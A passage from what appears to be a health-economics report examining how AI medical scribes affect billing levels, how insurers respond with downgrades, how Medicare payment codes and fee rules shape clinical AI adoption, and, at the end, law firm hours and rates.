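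UCSF is a single academic health system, and the doctors who used the scribe there were volunteers. Their billing was not rising faster than their colleagues' before they got the scribe, but doctors who planned to take on more patients might have signed up for that reason. The study also can't show whether the higher billing per visit was justified.

A second estimate, from the five-centre study by Rotenstein and colleagues, is lower. According to Advisory Board, the study found that a scribe added $167 a month in revenue per clinician, or about $2,000 a year. That is about $79 for each extra visit, close to Medicare's fee for a routine visit, so the extra visits could account for nearly all of the added revenue.

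### Larger increases from weaker comparisons

Several other sources report much bigger changes. Riverside Health compared its billing before and after it began using the Abridge scribe in 2024. KLAS studied a multihospital system that uses Suki's scribe. Suki distributes that study, and PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026) cites it. Trilliant Health, a data company, used insurance claims from 2018 to 2024 to track six large health systems that had publicly announced they were adopting scribes.

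| Source of the estimate | Comparison group | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Holmgren and colleagues | Non-adopters at UCSF | RVUs up 5.8%, or about $3,000 a year |
| Riverside, in Healthcare Brew | None reported | Work RVUs up 11% |
| KLAS and Suki, in PHTI | None reported | $1,004 a month, or about $12,000 a year |
| Trilliant Health | None | High-level share of returning patients' visits up 7 to 12 percentage points |

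Without a comparison group, an estimate includes the effects of everything else that changed over the same period, and doctors across the country were already billing at higher levels. An earlier Trilliant Health analysis found that the share of returning patients' office visits billed at level 4 rose from 38.5% in 2018 to 45.0% in 2023. The rules for choosing a level also changed in 2021, and doctors no longer had to document as much of the patient's history and examination. Scribes were not widespread for most of the period Trilliant Health studied, so its estimate of 7 to 12 points mainly reflects these other trends.

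Riverside's visit levels can't explain all of its 11% gain either. Frazier says the share of returning patients billed at level 4 rose by four percentage points and the share at level 5 by one, while the number of visits did not rise. Even if all of these visits had moved from level 3 to level 5, the average visit would have gained only 0.075 work units, or about 6% of the value of a level-3 visit. The rest must have come from new patients, hospital work or something unrelated to the scribe. Vendors also have good reason to publicise their most successful customers. Abridge published Riverside's figures, and Suki distributes the KLAS study.

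Studies with better comparison groups don't always find a smaller effect, though. Aslim and colleagues studied 1,868 physicians in a six-hospital academic network that introduced Abridge in stages. They compared physicians who had access with those still waiting for it, which should reduce the bias from physicians volunteering to use the tool. Access raised output by about 35 work RVUs a month, or 21%. Physicians had five or six more appointments a month and about three more visits at level 4 or 5.

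Six more visits at level 5 would bring in 16.8 units, and moving three existing visits from level 3 to level 5 would add 4.5, for a total of about 21 of the 35 units. The rest would have to come from procedures or other services. Physicians with access also averaged only 29 AI notes a month. If the scribe caused the whole increase, each note brought in an extra 1.2 units, almost as much as a level-3 visit. The 21% estimate is therefore probably too high, though it isn't clear why. The UCSF estimate is a better guide for now.

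### What insurers' claims show

Insurers have published larger studies, but these deal mainly with hospitals and with billing software in general. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents health insurers, had its data partner examine commercial claims from 2022 to early 2025. According to HFMA (2026), the hospital finance association, the analysis linked $2.3 billion in extra spending to AI-enabled coding, including at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care.

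Some hospitals diagnosed far more women with anaemia after childbirth but did not give significantly more transfusions, according to Digital Health Insights. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* puts the extra spending on maternity admissions at about $22 million. The hospitals may have been billing for a diagnosis that made no difference to care. But recording mild cases more fully would also raise diagnoses without raising transfusions, because many women with mild anaemia need only iron tablets.

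In September 2026, the association released a further estimate of $942 million over two years, as LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*. Again it found no matching rise in treatment. The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) calls accusations that AI has driven up billing "unsubstantiated" and says that they ignore other causes of the growth. Both sides have money at stake, and the insurers' evidence against AI is largely that billing rose as hospitals adopted the tools.

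A nationwide study of scribes and coding intensity, led by the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, may provide an independent answer. Coding intensity is how often doctors bill visits at higher levels or record more diagnoses per patient.

### Better records, more care or inflated bills

One explanation for the higher billing is that doctors used to bill too little and scribes correct this. Bobby DuPre, a medical information officer at the health system FMOL Health, told Advisory Board that burnt-out doctors often write the bare minimum in their notes, which usually supports billing at level 3. Some also bill low because they fear being accused of fraud.

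Patients may also be getting more care. The extra visits at UCSF are evidence for this, and a doctor with less typing to do may also deal with a second problem that would otherwise have waited. Aslim and colleagues argue that the rise in complex visits reflects care that doctors delivered, because the scribe records each visit more completely. But we would also expect more complete notes if doctors gave the same care and billed more for it, and Aslim and colleagues don't check the bills against the recordings.

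The third possibility is that some bills are inflated. A scribe may list a condition that the patient mentioned in passing and the doctor did nothing about, or suggest a code that a busy doctor accepts without much thought. Trilliant Health considers fraud unlikely because it would require a conspiracy among vendors or among doctors at unrelated health systems. But bills can gradually rise without a conspiracy if vendors compete on how much revenue they bring clinics and adjust their scribes' suggestions to increase it.

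Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by recording a random sample of visits, letting doctors use the scribe in only half of them, and asking professional coders to assign a billing level to each recording without seeing the bill. If doctors used to undercharge, bills for visits without a scribe would be lower than the coders' levels support. If scribes inflate bills, bills for visits with one would be higher than those levels support. If patients get more care, the recordings would show more complex visits when the doctor has a scribe. Prescriptions, tests and referrals would show whether doctors acted on the additional diagnoses.

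The obstacle is that recordings are soon deleted. The network that Aslim and colleagues studied keeps them for 30 days, and *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), notes that some tools may not store them at all.

Insurers would face higher costs even if every bill were correct. They agreed their fees when doctors routinely left some of their work unrecorded, so the price of a level-4 visit reflects how many such visits doctors used to bill. PHTI quotes a health plan that sees lower prices as the only remedy. In June 2026 the accounting firm PwC forecast that employers' medical costs would rise 9% in 2027 and named AI documentation as one of the largest causes, according to Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026).

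### Insurers downgrade claims

In October 2025 the insurer Cigna began paying many level-4 and level-5 claims one level lower unless the documentation clearly supports the higher level. Dai and colleagues report that Aetna Better Health runs similar reviews. Other plans look for doctors who bill at higher levels than colleagues with similar patients. Each downgrade costs the doctor about $50 on average, according to Advisory Board. At that rate, 61 downgrades a year, or slightly more than one a week, would cancel the $3,044 gain at UCSF.

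The UCSF data end in April 2025, before Cigna's policy took effect. A downgrade also differs from a denial, since the insurer still pays the claim but at a lower rate. The finding that denials did not rise is therefore little reassurance about what insurers will do next.

Dai and colleagues predict an arms race in which clinics with scribes earn more at first, and insurers respond with audits, automatic downgrades and lower fees when contracts come up for renewal. This could spread the technology. Suppose two clinics each bill $1 million a year, and a scribe costs $10,000 and raises billing by 3%. The first clinic to buy one gains $20,000. Once most clinics have scribes, insurers cut their fees by 3%. The clinic with a scribe then keeps about $989,000 after paying for it, while the clinic without one gets $970,000. Both have less than before scribes arrived, but a clinic is still about $19,000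 better off with a scribe than without one.

Downgrading gives doctors another reason to adopt AI scribes, because a detailed note is the best defence against it. PHTI warns that the cuts may fall hardest on providers without them, who tend to be smaller, more rural and independent. Daniel Polsky, who co-wrote the arms-race paper, expects the most sophisticated providers to win.

So far the evidence supports only the early stages of this prediction. PHTI says nobody yet knows how the downgrades affect total spending. Several plans have paused, delayed or withdrawn their policies after doctors and state regulators objected, and legislators in Missouri and Indiana have introduced bills to restrict downgrading by AI.

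### When added diagnoses pay instead

Fuller notes can raise revenue even under a fixed payment per patient, because Medicare Advantage plans receive more for sicker patients. Medicare calculates a risk score for each member, partly from the diagnoses that doctors record, and multiplies the plan's payment by it. Suppose a plan receives $12,000 a year for a member with an average score of 1.0. A newly recorded condition that raises the score to 1.15 adds $1,800, compared with the $40 from billing one visit a level higher.

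Scribes seem to increase the number of recorded diagnoses. Dai and colleagues cite a 14% rise in the number of diagnoses per visit that count towards risk scores at Riverside, and a rise from 3.0 to 4.1 diagnoses of any kind per visit at Texas Oncology. These reports have the same weaknesses as Riverside's billing figures. The incentive to record more diagnoses is older than AI scribes. Trilliant Health notes that Kaiser Permanente, a large insurer and care provider, agreed to pay $556 million to settle federal allegations about its diagnosis coding.

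Under fee-for-service, a clinic is paid more when it bills a higher visit level. In Medicare Advantage, the extra payment for added diagnoses goes to the plan, and a clinic that the plan pays per visit gets a share only if its contract provides for one. Medicare can also take the money back by lowering risk-adjusted payments to all plans, which hurts the plans and clinics that did not add diagnoses.

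### Fee-for-service and the spread of scribes

Fee-for-service payment has not held back the adoption of AI scribes. In the network that Aslim and colleagues studied, 56% of physicians used the tool within a month of getting access, and nearly all had tried it within 14 months. PHTI cites a survey in which every large health system that responded was adopting AI for clinical documentation. The incentive model predicts this because scribes shorten unpaid work without replacing the paid visit.

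It is hard to tell how much fee-for-service payment sped up the adoption of scribes. In March 2025, adoption was already among the fastest in recent healthcare history, although early adopters could not yet tell whether scribes made money, according to PHTI's *Expert taskforce explores potential for AI-enabled technologies*. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account of the rollout at Cleveland Clinic, attributes the rapid uptake largely to clinicians who wanted relief from paperwork. Health services in England, which don't bill for visits as American clinics do, are also introducing scribes, as *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* describes.

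Scribes would therefore probably have spread quickly under almost any method of payment. Fee-for-service gave American executives a second reason to keep paying for them once the time savings turned out to be small, and it encouraged vendors to build tools that help with billing as well as notes. Frazier says the change in visit levels at Riverside "more than pays" for the scribe. A clinic that earned nothing from higher visit levels would have to justify the same subscription by the roughly 16 minutes it saves in a full day of appointments, or by its effect on burnout.

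## Payment codes and the uptake of clinical AI

An AI scribe can raise a clinic's income through fees the clinic already charges. Software that diagnoses an eye disease or measures plaque in an artery usually can't, so the clinic must absorb the cost or charge someone separately for it. In the United States, charging an insurer separately requires a billing code. Researchers can therefore use insurance records to check whether clinical AI spreads where clinics can bill for it.

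### From a temporary code to a national price

American clinics take their codes from Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), a catalogue that the American Medical Association maintains. In American Medical Association's *How CPT® codes pave the path for AI in clinical practice*, the association argues that a code helps even apart from the price, because the service can then pass through the records systems, claims software and insurer contracts that clinics already have. A new service usually goes through four steps:

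1. The association's editorial panel gives it a temporary code, mainly to collect data on how widely clinics use it.
2. Clinics start to bill with the code. Medicare usually has no national price at this stage, so the regional contractors that process its claims decide what to pay, and private insurers negotiate their own rates.
3. After five years the panel reviews the code and makes it permanent if the service qualifies.
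4. Medicare gives the permanent code relative value units (RVUs), which produce a national price.

Autonomous screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, went through this process unusually fast. LumineticsCore photographs the back of the eye and diagnoses the disease itself, and the clinic refers patients with more than mild disease to a specialist. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the product in 2018, and a permanent payment code followed in January 2021. According to a July 2026 briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Medicare let its contractors set the price for the first year and set national values from 2022.

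The national price was only about $45, because Medicare's formula is a poor fit for this kind of service. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the code has no work units, since no doctor reads the image. It has 1.34 practice expense units, compared with 0.53 for the nearest service without AI. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, had declined to count a recommended $25 per use for the AI analysis as a direct cost. If a clinic pays the vendor $25, it has about $20 left for the camera, the staff and the room. The paper cites researchers who argue that some clinics lose money on every patient they screen this way.

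Private insurers can be more generous. In Anthem's contracts in California and New York, the median price for the same screening was about $128.

### What insurance claims record

Wu and colleagues searched 11 billion claims, mostly from commercial health plans, for codes that apply only to AI. They found 16 procedures that clinics could bill for between January 2018 and June 2023.

| Procedure | Code began | Claims | Medicare price | Median private price |
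|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood flow in the heart's arteries, from a CT scan | June 2018 | 67,306 | $930 | $910 |
| Autonomous retinal screening | January 2021 | 15,097 | $45 | $128 |
| Plaque in the heart's arteries, from a CT scan | January 2021 | 4,459 | None given | $693 |
| The other 13 procedures | 2021 or later | 4,648 | Mostly none | Varied |

The first two procedures accounted for 90% of the AI claims. All 16 together made up about one claim in 120,000, though most of the codes were less than 18 months old. A code alone does little to increase uptake, since two of the codes had never appeared on a claim and three had appeared only once.

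A high price doesn't guarantee heavy use either. The codes for retinal screening and plaque analysis took effect in the same month, and clinics used the retinal screening code more than three times as often, even though its private price was less than a fifth of that for plaque analysis. Retinal screening had a permanent code and a national Medicare price, which may have helped. But it is also a routine check for a very common disease and needs only a camera, while plaque analysis needs a CT scan of the heart.

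Later counts show fast growth from a tiny base. Liao (2026), in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, found that the number of AI services used by 16 million privately insured adults rose from 335 in 2018 to 6,939 in 2023. Only about one patient in 1,900 received any over that period. Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries* reports that Medicare claims for AI-enabled care rose from 4,135 to 157,956 over the same years.

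Some of the Medicare growth may have had little to do with payment. In 2023, the first year the service had a payment code, almost 40,000 patients received an AI analysis of an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Manatt thinks a clinical trial at the Mayo Clinic probably explains this. In Minnesota, where the clinic is based, nearly 13,000 of every million Medicare patients received AI services, compared with 136 in Vermont.

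Clinics also kept using AI when Medicare refused to pay. Morton's *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims* describes a study of radiologists who billed Medicare for 1,507 AI services in 2018 and 53,586 in 2023. Medicare paid for 28% of the services in 2018 and 32% in 2023. Over the six years, the radiologists collected $8 million and missed out on $16.4 million. The researchers couldn't establish why Medicare refused the claims. Some hospitals may have wanted the software for research or to attract patients, and others may have expected payment to improve.

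Sources disagree about whether Medicare set a national price for the blood-flow analysis. Wu and colleagues say that it set a national office rate of $930 in November 2021. Manatt says that in 2023 retinal screening was the only service on its list with a standard national amount, and that contractors priced the rest. If Manatt is right, the blood-flow analysis, the most widely used AI service, grew for years without the national price that developers seek.

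### Tools that have no code of their own

According to Morton, the FDA has authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices since 2016, about 81% of them, or nearly a thousand, for radiology. Serif Health, which sells data on medical prices, counted 21 groups of AI procedures with billing codes in March 2026. These counts alone don't show that clinics ignore the other tools because nobody pays for them.

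Claims data can't show the full uptake of clinical AI, because they don't record the use of tools without their own payment code. A radiologist who reads a chest X-ray with AI bills for an ordinary chest X-ray. Clinics bill for modern AI that reads mammograms under the same code as the old computer-aided detection software, and manufacturers build other AI into the scanner. Wu and colleagues left such products out of their count and warn that it therefore underrepresents radiology.

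Some tools without a payment code earn money in other ways. RadNet, a chain of imaging centres, offered patients an AI reading of their mammogram for an out-of-pocket fee of $60. Medicare has paid hospitals a temporary supplement for Viz.ai's stroke software, which alerts specialists to a blocked artery. A hospital may also buy a tool that saves its radiologists time even if no insurer pays extra for it, as the earlier example of the clinic with shorter visits suggests.

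Codes may also follow demand. The editorial panel looks for evidence of widespread use before it makes a code permanent, so we should expect services with permanent codes to be popular even if payment has no effect. The blood-flow analysis got its own code partly because no version without AI existed. It also gave cardiologists a measurement they could otherwise get only by threading a wire into the artery, so some hospitals would have wanted it at any price.

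A better test would compare similar clinics on either side of a regional boundary during the period when regional contractors set different prices for the same code. If payment drives adoption, the clinics that were paid more should have used the software more. Researchers could also check whether retinal screening grew faster from January 2022 in places where the new national price was higher than the old local one. The closest existing evidence comes from the laws on 3D mammography, and it suggests a moderate effect.

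Clinics adopted AI very unevenly, even though the same codes were available everywhere. In Wu and colleagues' data, 71% of postal areas with an academic hospital had at least one billing claim for AI, compared with 9% of other areas. Academic hospitals tend to be large, so they had more chances to record a claim. They also have specialists and technical staff who can install and check new software.

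### Clinics that are not paid by the service

PHTI argues that clinics not paid by fee-for-service have better incentives to use clinical AI but have still been slow to adopt it. These clinics should use more of it if fee-for-service is what holds it back. PHTI's main evidence is a survey of 276 organisations with accountable care contracts, under which a group of doctors and hospitals takes responsibility for what its patients' care costs. Only a third had adopted digital technology for what PHTI calls a high-priority chronic condition.

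*Provision of Digital Health Technologies for Opioid Use Disorder Treatment* (Miller-Rosales, Morden and colleagues, 2023) found that 27% of the organisations surveyed offered remote therapy and tracking for opioid addiction, 15% offered virtual support from people in recovery, and 9% offered digital recovery programmes. Most of these technologies connect patients to a therapist or peer through a screen, and few resemble AI that adjusts medicines by itself. Organisations that already had ordinary addiction services were more likely to use the digital ones, which suggests that they were adding to those services rather than replacing them.

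The survey also had no comparison group of organisations without such contracts, and an accountable care contract is a weak form of fixed payment. Suppose AI makes a $100 visit unnecessary, and the organisation keeps half of whatever it saves Medicare. The clinic loses $100 at once, and the organisation receives $50, perhaps a year later. Unless the clinic can fill the empty appointment, the two together are $50 worse off. Under capitation they would have lost nothing. The survey therefore shows that sharing savings hasn't produced rapid adoption of digital tools, but it is weak evidence of what full capitation would do.

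Two of the claims studies allow a rough comparison, but neither is conclusive. Manatt found similar rates of AI use in ordinary Medicare and in Medicare Advantage, where the government pays private plans a fixed amount per member. But those plans often pay doctors by the service, so doctors may have the same incentive to use the software in both. Liao found that HMO members made up 12% of privately insured patients who received AI services, compared with 44% for preferred provider plans, which give patients a wider choice of doctors. These figures are shares of users, not rates of use. If HMO members also made up 12% of all the privately insured patients, they received AI services at the average rate.

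Insurance claims are a poor measure of AI use in organisations that don't depend on them. Kaiser Permanente is both insurer and care provider, so it has less reason than an independent clinic to record each use of a tool under a separate code. England's National Health Service doesn't use American billing codes. A fair comparison would have to measure use of the tools directly, for example by counting how many patients with diabetes had their eyes screened by AI at Kaiser and at nearby fee-for-service clinics.

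Evidence from salaried systems is thin but fits the incentive model. The Danish and Swedish hospitals mentioned earlier were willing to test AI that replaces some of a radiologist's readings, while American radiology bodies opposed autonomous interpretation. This contrast doesn't show that Danish or Swedish hospitals use more AI overall.

Dutch hospitals don't use the American payment codes, yet there too AI is more common in academic hospitals than in general ones. A survey that Wu and colleagues cite found AI in clinical use at 57% of academic hospitals and 14% of general ones. The main obstacles were budgets and fitting the software into existing computer systems.

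### Other reasons for slow adoption

PHTI names medical liability, professional licensing and regulation as further barriers, though it doesn't estimate how much each matters. These barriers are especially important for autonomous AI. If software changes a patient's blood pressure medicine and the patient collapses, a court may have to decide whether the doctor, the clinic or the developer is responsible. Salaried doctors have as much reason to worry about that as doctors paid fee-for-service.

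Clinics also have to reorganise their work around the tool. Someone must decide when the AI may act alone, who checks it and what happens when it raises an alarm at night. Slow internet connections and poor lighting have hampered retinal screening. One clinician at PHTI's workshop complained that assistive AI "just ends up dropping more work on clinicians", who must review readings between visits when they could be seeing patients. The complaint is about payment as well as workflow, because clinicians can bill for the visits but not for much of the reviewing.

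Reorganisation is harder to justify when a clinic has several insurers that pay in different ways. Suppose a new way of treating high blood pressure costs a clinic $100,000 a year to run and would save $300,000 in staff time if it covered every patient. A clinic entirely on capitation would adopt it. If only a fifth of the patients are on capitation and the clinic limits the programme to them, it saves $60,000 in staff time, which leaves it $40,000 worse off after running costs. Extending the programme to everyone would spread the cost, but the clinic would lose income from visits that other insurers pay for. A modest amount of capitation may therefore barely increase adoption, and a study of clinics with a few capitated patients could wrongly conclude that capitation doesn't encourage it.

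### The 2.5% efficiency adjustment

When a service gets faster to perform, Medicare has usually waited for a review of that service before lowering its fee. In 2026 it also introduced a general reduction, called the "efficiency adjustment." The American College of Cardiology's *Dive Into the 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule* (2025) explains that the adjustment took 2.5% off the work units of nearly all services without a time-based code, and 2.5% off the estimated time doctors spend performing them. Medicare plans to recalculate and apply it every three years.

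According to Holland & Knight (2025), CMS calculated the 2.5% cut by adding up five years of the productivity adjustment in the Medicare Economic Index, which tracks the cost of running a medical practice. It did not measure individual procedures. The cut applies to operations, scans and most tests. CMS exempted time-based services such as psychotherapy, care management and timed rehabilitation, along with services on its telehealth list, certain maternity codes and services new in 2026.

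Time-based services are exempt because of how they are priced. A therapist who works more efficiently must still spend about 45 minutes with the patient to bill for a 45-minute session, so Medicare has no efficiency gain to recover. By contrast, a radiologist who learns to read a scan in eight minutes instead of ten collects the same fee for less work. Open Minds' *Final Medicare Physician Fee Schedule For 2026 Includes Policies To Address Undervaluation* reports that CMS also wanted to correct what it regarded as years of overpaying for procedures and underpaying for primary care.

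For the $99 service used earlier to illustrate the fee formula, the 2.5% adjustment lowers the work units from 1.5 to about 1.46 and the fee to $97.76. A doctor whose software cuts the time by a third is therefore paid $1.24 less per service. The full review in that example eventually lowered the work units to 1.2, a level that repeated cuts of 2.5% every three years would not reach until 2050. The adjustment recovers the gains from slow, general improvements in productivity but would miss most of the gain from a sudden one.

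A review of one service can discourage doctors from adopting a tool that saves time, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center fears. But the efficiency adjustment takes 2.5% from every radiologist, whether or not they use AI. An individual practice can't avoid the cut by working slowly, and if anything it has more reason to look for ways to save time.

Medicare's cut to work units has almost no effect on two kinds of AI, scribes and autonomous retinal screening. Office visits are exempt even though doctors may bill them by complexity instead of time, so Medicare doesn't reduce payment for the minutes an AI scribe saves. Autonomous retinal screening has no work units to cut. The cut applies mainly to procedures and scan readings, where assistive AI may help a doctor finish sooner but the doctor still bills for the work.

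### What the 2027 fee schedule changes

CMS issued the final fee schedule for 2027 on November 4, 2026. Payment rates will fall by 2.3% for most doctors and by 1.8% for those in qualifying alternative payment models, according to Healthcare Dive's *Medicare finalizes physician pay cut for 2027* (2026). KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026) attributes most of the fall to the end of a 2.5% increase that Congress had granted for 2026 only. The fall is not a second efficiency adjustment; on the three-year timetable, the next one is due in 2029.

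CMS did adopt another cut with a similar purpose. When a doctor performs a minor procedure and an office visit on the same day, Medicare will pay 20% less for the cheaper service, on the grounds that some of the work overlaps. CMS had proposed a 50% cut in July. It is also simplifying the formula for practice expenses. That could eventually matter for AI, because software counts as a practice expense and the formula has relied on surveys of doctors' costs from 2007 or earlier.

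The schedule's rules on remote monitoring may have the most immediate effect on AI. Companies such as Cadence work with primary care practices to track patients' blood pressure at home, using an AI system and a remote team that adjusts medicines. CMS's *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026) proposed paying for remote monitoring only when the practice's own employees do it. After the virtual care industry objected, CMS delayed ending payment for outside companies until 2029 (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS postpones RPM payment halt for 2 years*). Practices that rely on a contractor have two years to bring the work in-house or find another way to pay for it.

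In its July proposal, CMS mostly asked questions about AI. It requested comments on how payment for primary care should account for technology, and on whether it should pay for clinical software consistently across hospitals and doctors' offices. It also proposed to give doctors credit for using AI, under a programme that adjusts their pay based on quality. None of these steps would set a general fee for AI, and it could take several more annual rules for the answers to affect what a clinic earns.

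### A separate fee for the software

CMS went further in its companion rule for hospital outpatient departments, proposing in July 2026 to treat 36 codes as a new category called "Software as a Medical Service". The rule would move 21 of them, including retinal screening and software that predicts fractures from a CT scan, to a new payment track (Connecticut Hospital Association, *Daily News Clip*, 2026). This track, which the medical payment blog Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) calls a "holding pen", would pay rates close to those of 2026 while CMS works out a permanent method.

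Congress is considering a bill, the Health Tech Investment Act, that would make payment for FDA-authorised AI more lasting. According to Wilson Sonsini, it would base the payment on costs the manufacturer reports and keep the service in its payment group for at least five years. Neither chamber's version had left committee by late July.

A separate fee gives developers a clear way to earn money and makes use of the tool visible in claims. But each additional use of the software costs very little, so a hospital paid per use has a reason to run it on patients who won't benefit. Computer-aided mammography showed how widespread such use can become. Guaranteeing the fee for five years would worsen the problem if the software became much cheaper to run during that time, because insurers would keep paying the old rate.

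### Paying for the care

Sharif Vakili, a doctor at Stanford, and colleagues propose paying for the treatment instead of the device. HFMA's *Fee-for-service payment approach creates obstacles to AI adoption by physicians* (2026) explains their reasoning. A doctor who bills by time loses income when AI shortens a visit from 30 minutes to 15, and a doctor who prescribes an autonomous tool gives up easy visits. Under their proposal, the doctor would bill for care delivered with AI based on how complex the care is, so finishing sooner wouldn't lower the fee. Katie Gilfillan of HFMA likes that the patient's own doctor stays in charge.

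The proposal removes the penalty for being fast, but that penalty applies to fewer visits than the example suggests. Doctors can already bill most office visits by complexity, and those who do so lose nothing when a visit gets shorter. The proposal could also be expensive, because a doctor who halves the length of each visit could see twice as many patients at the same fee. That may be worth the money where patients wait months for an appointment. Elsewhere, the insurer pays twice as much in total for extra visits that may add little, which is why PHTI wants fees to fall as AI reduces the work.

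If a doctor must supervise every patient in order to bill, the number of doctors also limits the number of patients, even when the software could safely manage many more.

### ACCESS and payment for results

Medicare's ACCESS model, which began in July 2026, pays for results. It covers chronic conditions in three areas: heart and metabolic disease, muscle and joint problems, and mental health. PHTI reports that more than 150 organisations are taking part and that the model will run for ten years. Medicare pays half the fee in advance and withholds the rest until it sees whether patients have met their targets. Insurers that cover 165 million Americans have promised to adopt a similar model by 2028.

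ACCESS doesn't require AI, but its low rates favour it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the full payment is $400 per patient per year, with $200 paid in advance and the rest only if the patient meets the target. A nurse-led service that costs $300 per patient makes $100 when a patient meets the target and loses $100 when one doesn't, so it needs more than half its patients to meet the target to make a profit. An automated service that costs $120 per patient makes $280 when a patient meets the target and $80 when one doesn't. The extra $200 gives it a strong reason to help patients improve, but it would make a profit even if none of them did. Whether this would be true at the real rates depends on what automated care costs, and ACCESS is too new to have results.

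Participants in the model can't collect other Medicare payments for the patients they enrol. This prevents double billing, but it also discourages ordinary clinics from joining, because they would have to give up their usual fees for those patients. PHTI expects the model to speed up AI adoption mainly among new companies outside the traditional system. In the HFMA article, Gilfillan objects that this splits up care. A patient with diabetes, depression and a bad knee might deal with a technology company for some conditions and a family doctor for the rest. The doctor can bill for helping coordinate care, but the company would have the money and make the daily decisions.

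Payment for results works only if someone can measure the result and credit it to the right provider. Blood pressure meets these conditions fairly well, but much of primary care doesn't, because patients have several illnesses, take several treatments and see several doctors. Companies might also prefer to enrol patients who are likely to meet the target anyway, unless Medicare adjusts the targets to prevent it.

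### PHTI's three principles

PHTI's report sets out three principles for future payment. Payers should pay for AI only if it improves on the care patients would actually have received without it, for example by lowering total costs or giving more people access. Payment should depend on results, with safeguards against overuse, such as withheld fees. Rates should start high enough to encourage early adoption, then fall as evidence accumulates and the software gets cheaper to run.

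The first and third principles are hard to satisfy together. A new tool has little evidence behind it, so a payer that requires proof of better care will pay nothing at the stage when, under the third principle, it should pay generously. Paying generously from the start, however, may repeat Medicare's experience with computer-aided mammography. One compromise would be a high introductory rate that expires unless the developer completes a trial by a fixed date. Withdrawing that rate would still be difficult once clinics had bought the equipment and relied on the income.

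Lowering payment rates as adoption grows can also discourage further adoption. Workshop participants warned that clinics might respond to lower fees by avoiding AI, using it only for profitable patients or moving to better-paid services. Developers will invest less if they expect the price to drop as soon as a product succeeds. An investor at the workshop praised ACCESS for its ten-year term because "capital flees uncertainty". Announcing a schedule of reductions in advance would give investors some certainty, but Medicare would then have to guess how fast the cost of AI will fall.

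## Law firm hours, rates and AI use in market data

Lawyers have no equivalent of a medical payment code, so no public record shows which work they did with AI. But several companies publish figures on law firms' hours, rates and revenue. If AI were already costing firms money under hourly billing, their hours should be falling, and so should their revenue unless higher rates made up the difference. Neither hours nor revenue fell for American firms as a whole in 2025 or the first half of 2026.

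### Revenue and hours in 2025

The hundred highest-grossing US law firms, known as the Am Law 100, took in $178.95 billion in 2025, 13.0% more than in 2024, according to LawFuel's *2026 Am Law 100* (2026). Average profit per equity partner rose by 14.0%. Revenue per lawyer rose at 92 of the hundred firms, according to Above the Law (2026).

Very little of this growth came from selling more time. At the 50 Am Law 100 firms in Thomson Reuters' sample, billable hours rose by 0.1%, while the rates such firms agreed with clients rose by about 9.3%. Together, these increases would raise revenue by only about 9.4%. The rest of the 13% may come from differences in what the sources count. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) points out that the revenue totals include non-hourly fees and overseas offices, while the hours come from a subset of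 firms and matters.

Hours grew faster at smaller firms. Across all 184 firms in Thomson Reuters' sample, hours rose by 1.9%, compared with an average of 0.6% since 2010. At the largest firms, hours fell for part of the year, including by 0.6% in the second quarter (Above the Law, 2025). The table compares the Am Law 100 with midsize firms (those ranked below the top 200), using figures from Thomson Reuters and its research institute.

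| Growth on a year earlier | Am Law 100 | Midsize firms |
|---|---|---|
| Hours, second half of 2025 | Under 2% | Nearly 5% |
| Hours, first quarter of 2026 | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Agreed rates, 2025 | 9.3% | 6.0% |
| Agreed rates, first quarter of 2026 | 9.8% | 5.3% |

Thomson Reuters thinks companies with tight legal budgets sent routine work to cheaper firms. The average standard rate at Am Law 100 firms passed $1,000 an hour in 2025, while other firms averaged about $600.

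Thomson Reuters also reports that clients paid less per hour for the average legal service in 2025 than in 2024, although the average firm raised its rates by 7.3%. That would require a lot of work to move to cheaper providers. For example, clients who split their hours equally between firms charging $1,000 and firms charging $600 pay an average of $800 an hour. If both rates rise by 7%, the average stays below $800 only if the cheaper firms' share of hours grows from 50% to more than 63%. If hours grew five percentage points faster at the cheaper firms, their share would rise to only about 51%. If the finding is right, much of the work must have gone to firms outside the sample or to cheaper lawyers.

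Demand grew mainly because companies sought legal advice on tariffs, changes in regulation and geopolitical tension, which had little to do with AI. This extra work could easily have hidden any reduction in hours from AI.

Hours per lawyer are a somewhat better measure of AI's effect, because they fall when lawyers finish sooner and the firm doesn't give them more work. Headcount in the sample grew by 2.9% in 2025, about one percentage point faster than total hours, so hours per lawyer fell by about 1%. In the first quarter of 2026, they were 0.4% lower than a year earlier, according to the Thomson Reuters Institute. But hiring ahead of demand would also reduce hours per lawyer, and by the second quarter they were rising at the 200 largest firms.

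Hourly billing hasn't stopped firms from buying technology. They spent 9.7% more on it in 2025, and their combined spending on technology and knowledge management (the systems and staff that organise a firm's know-how) was up 11.6% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Thomson Reuters Institute. But these budgets cover much besides AI, and a firm can buy an AI tool that its lawyers rarely use on billable work.

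### Faster growth in 2026

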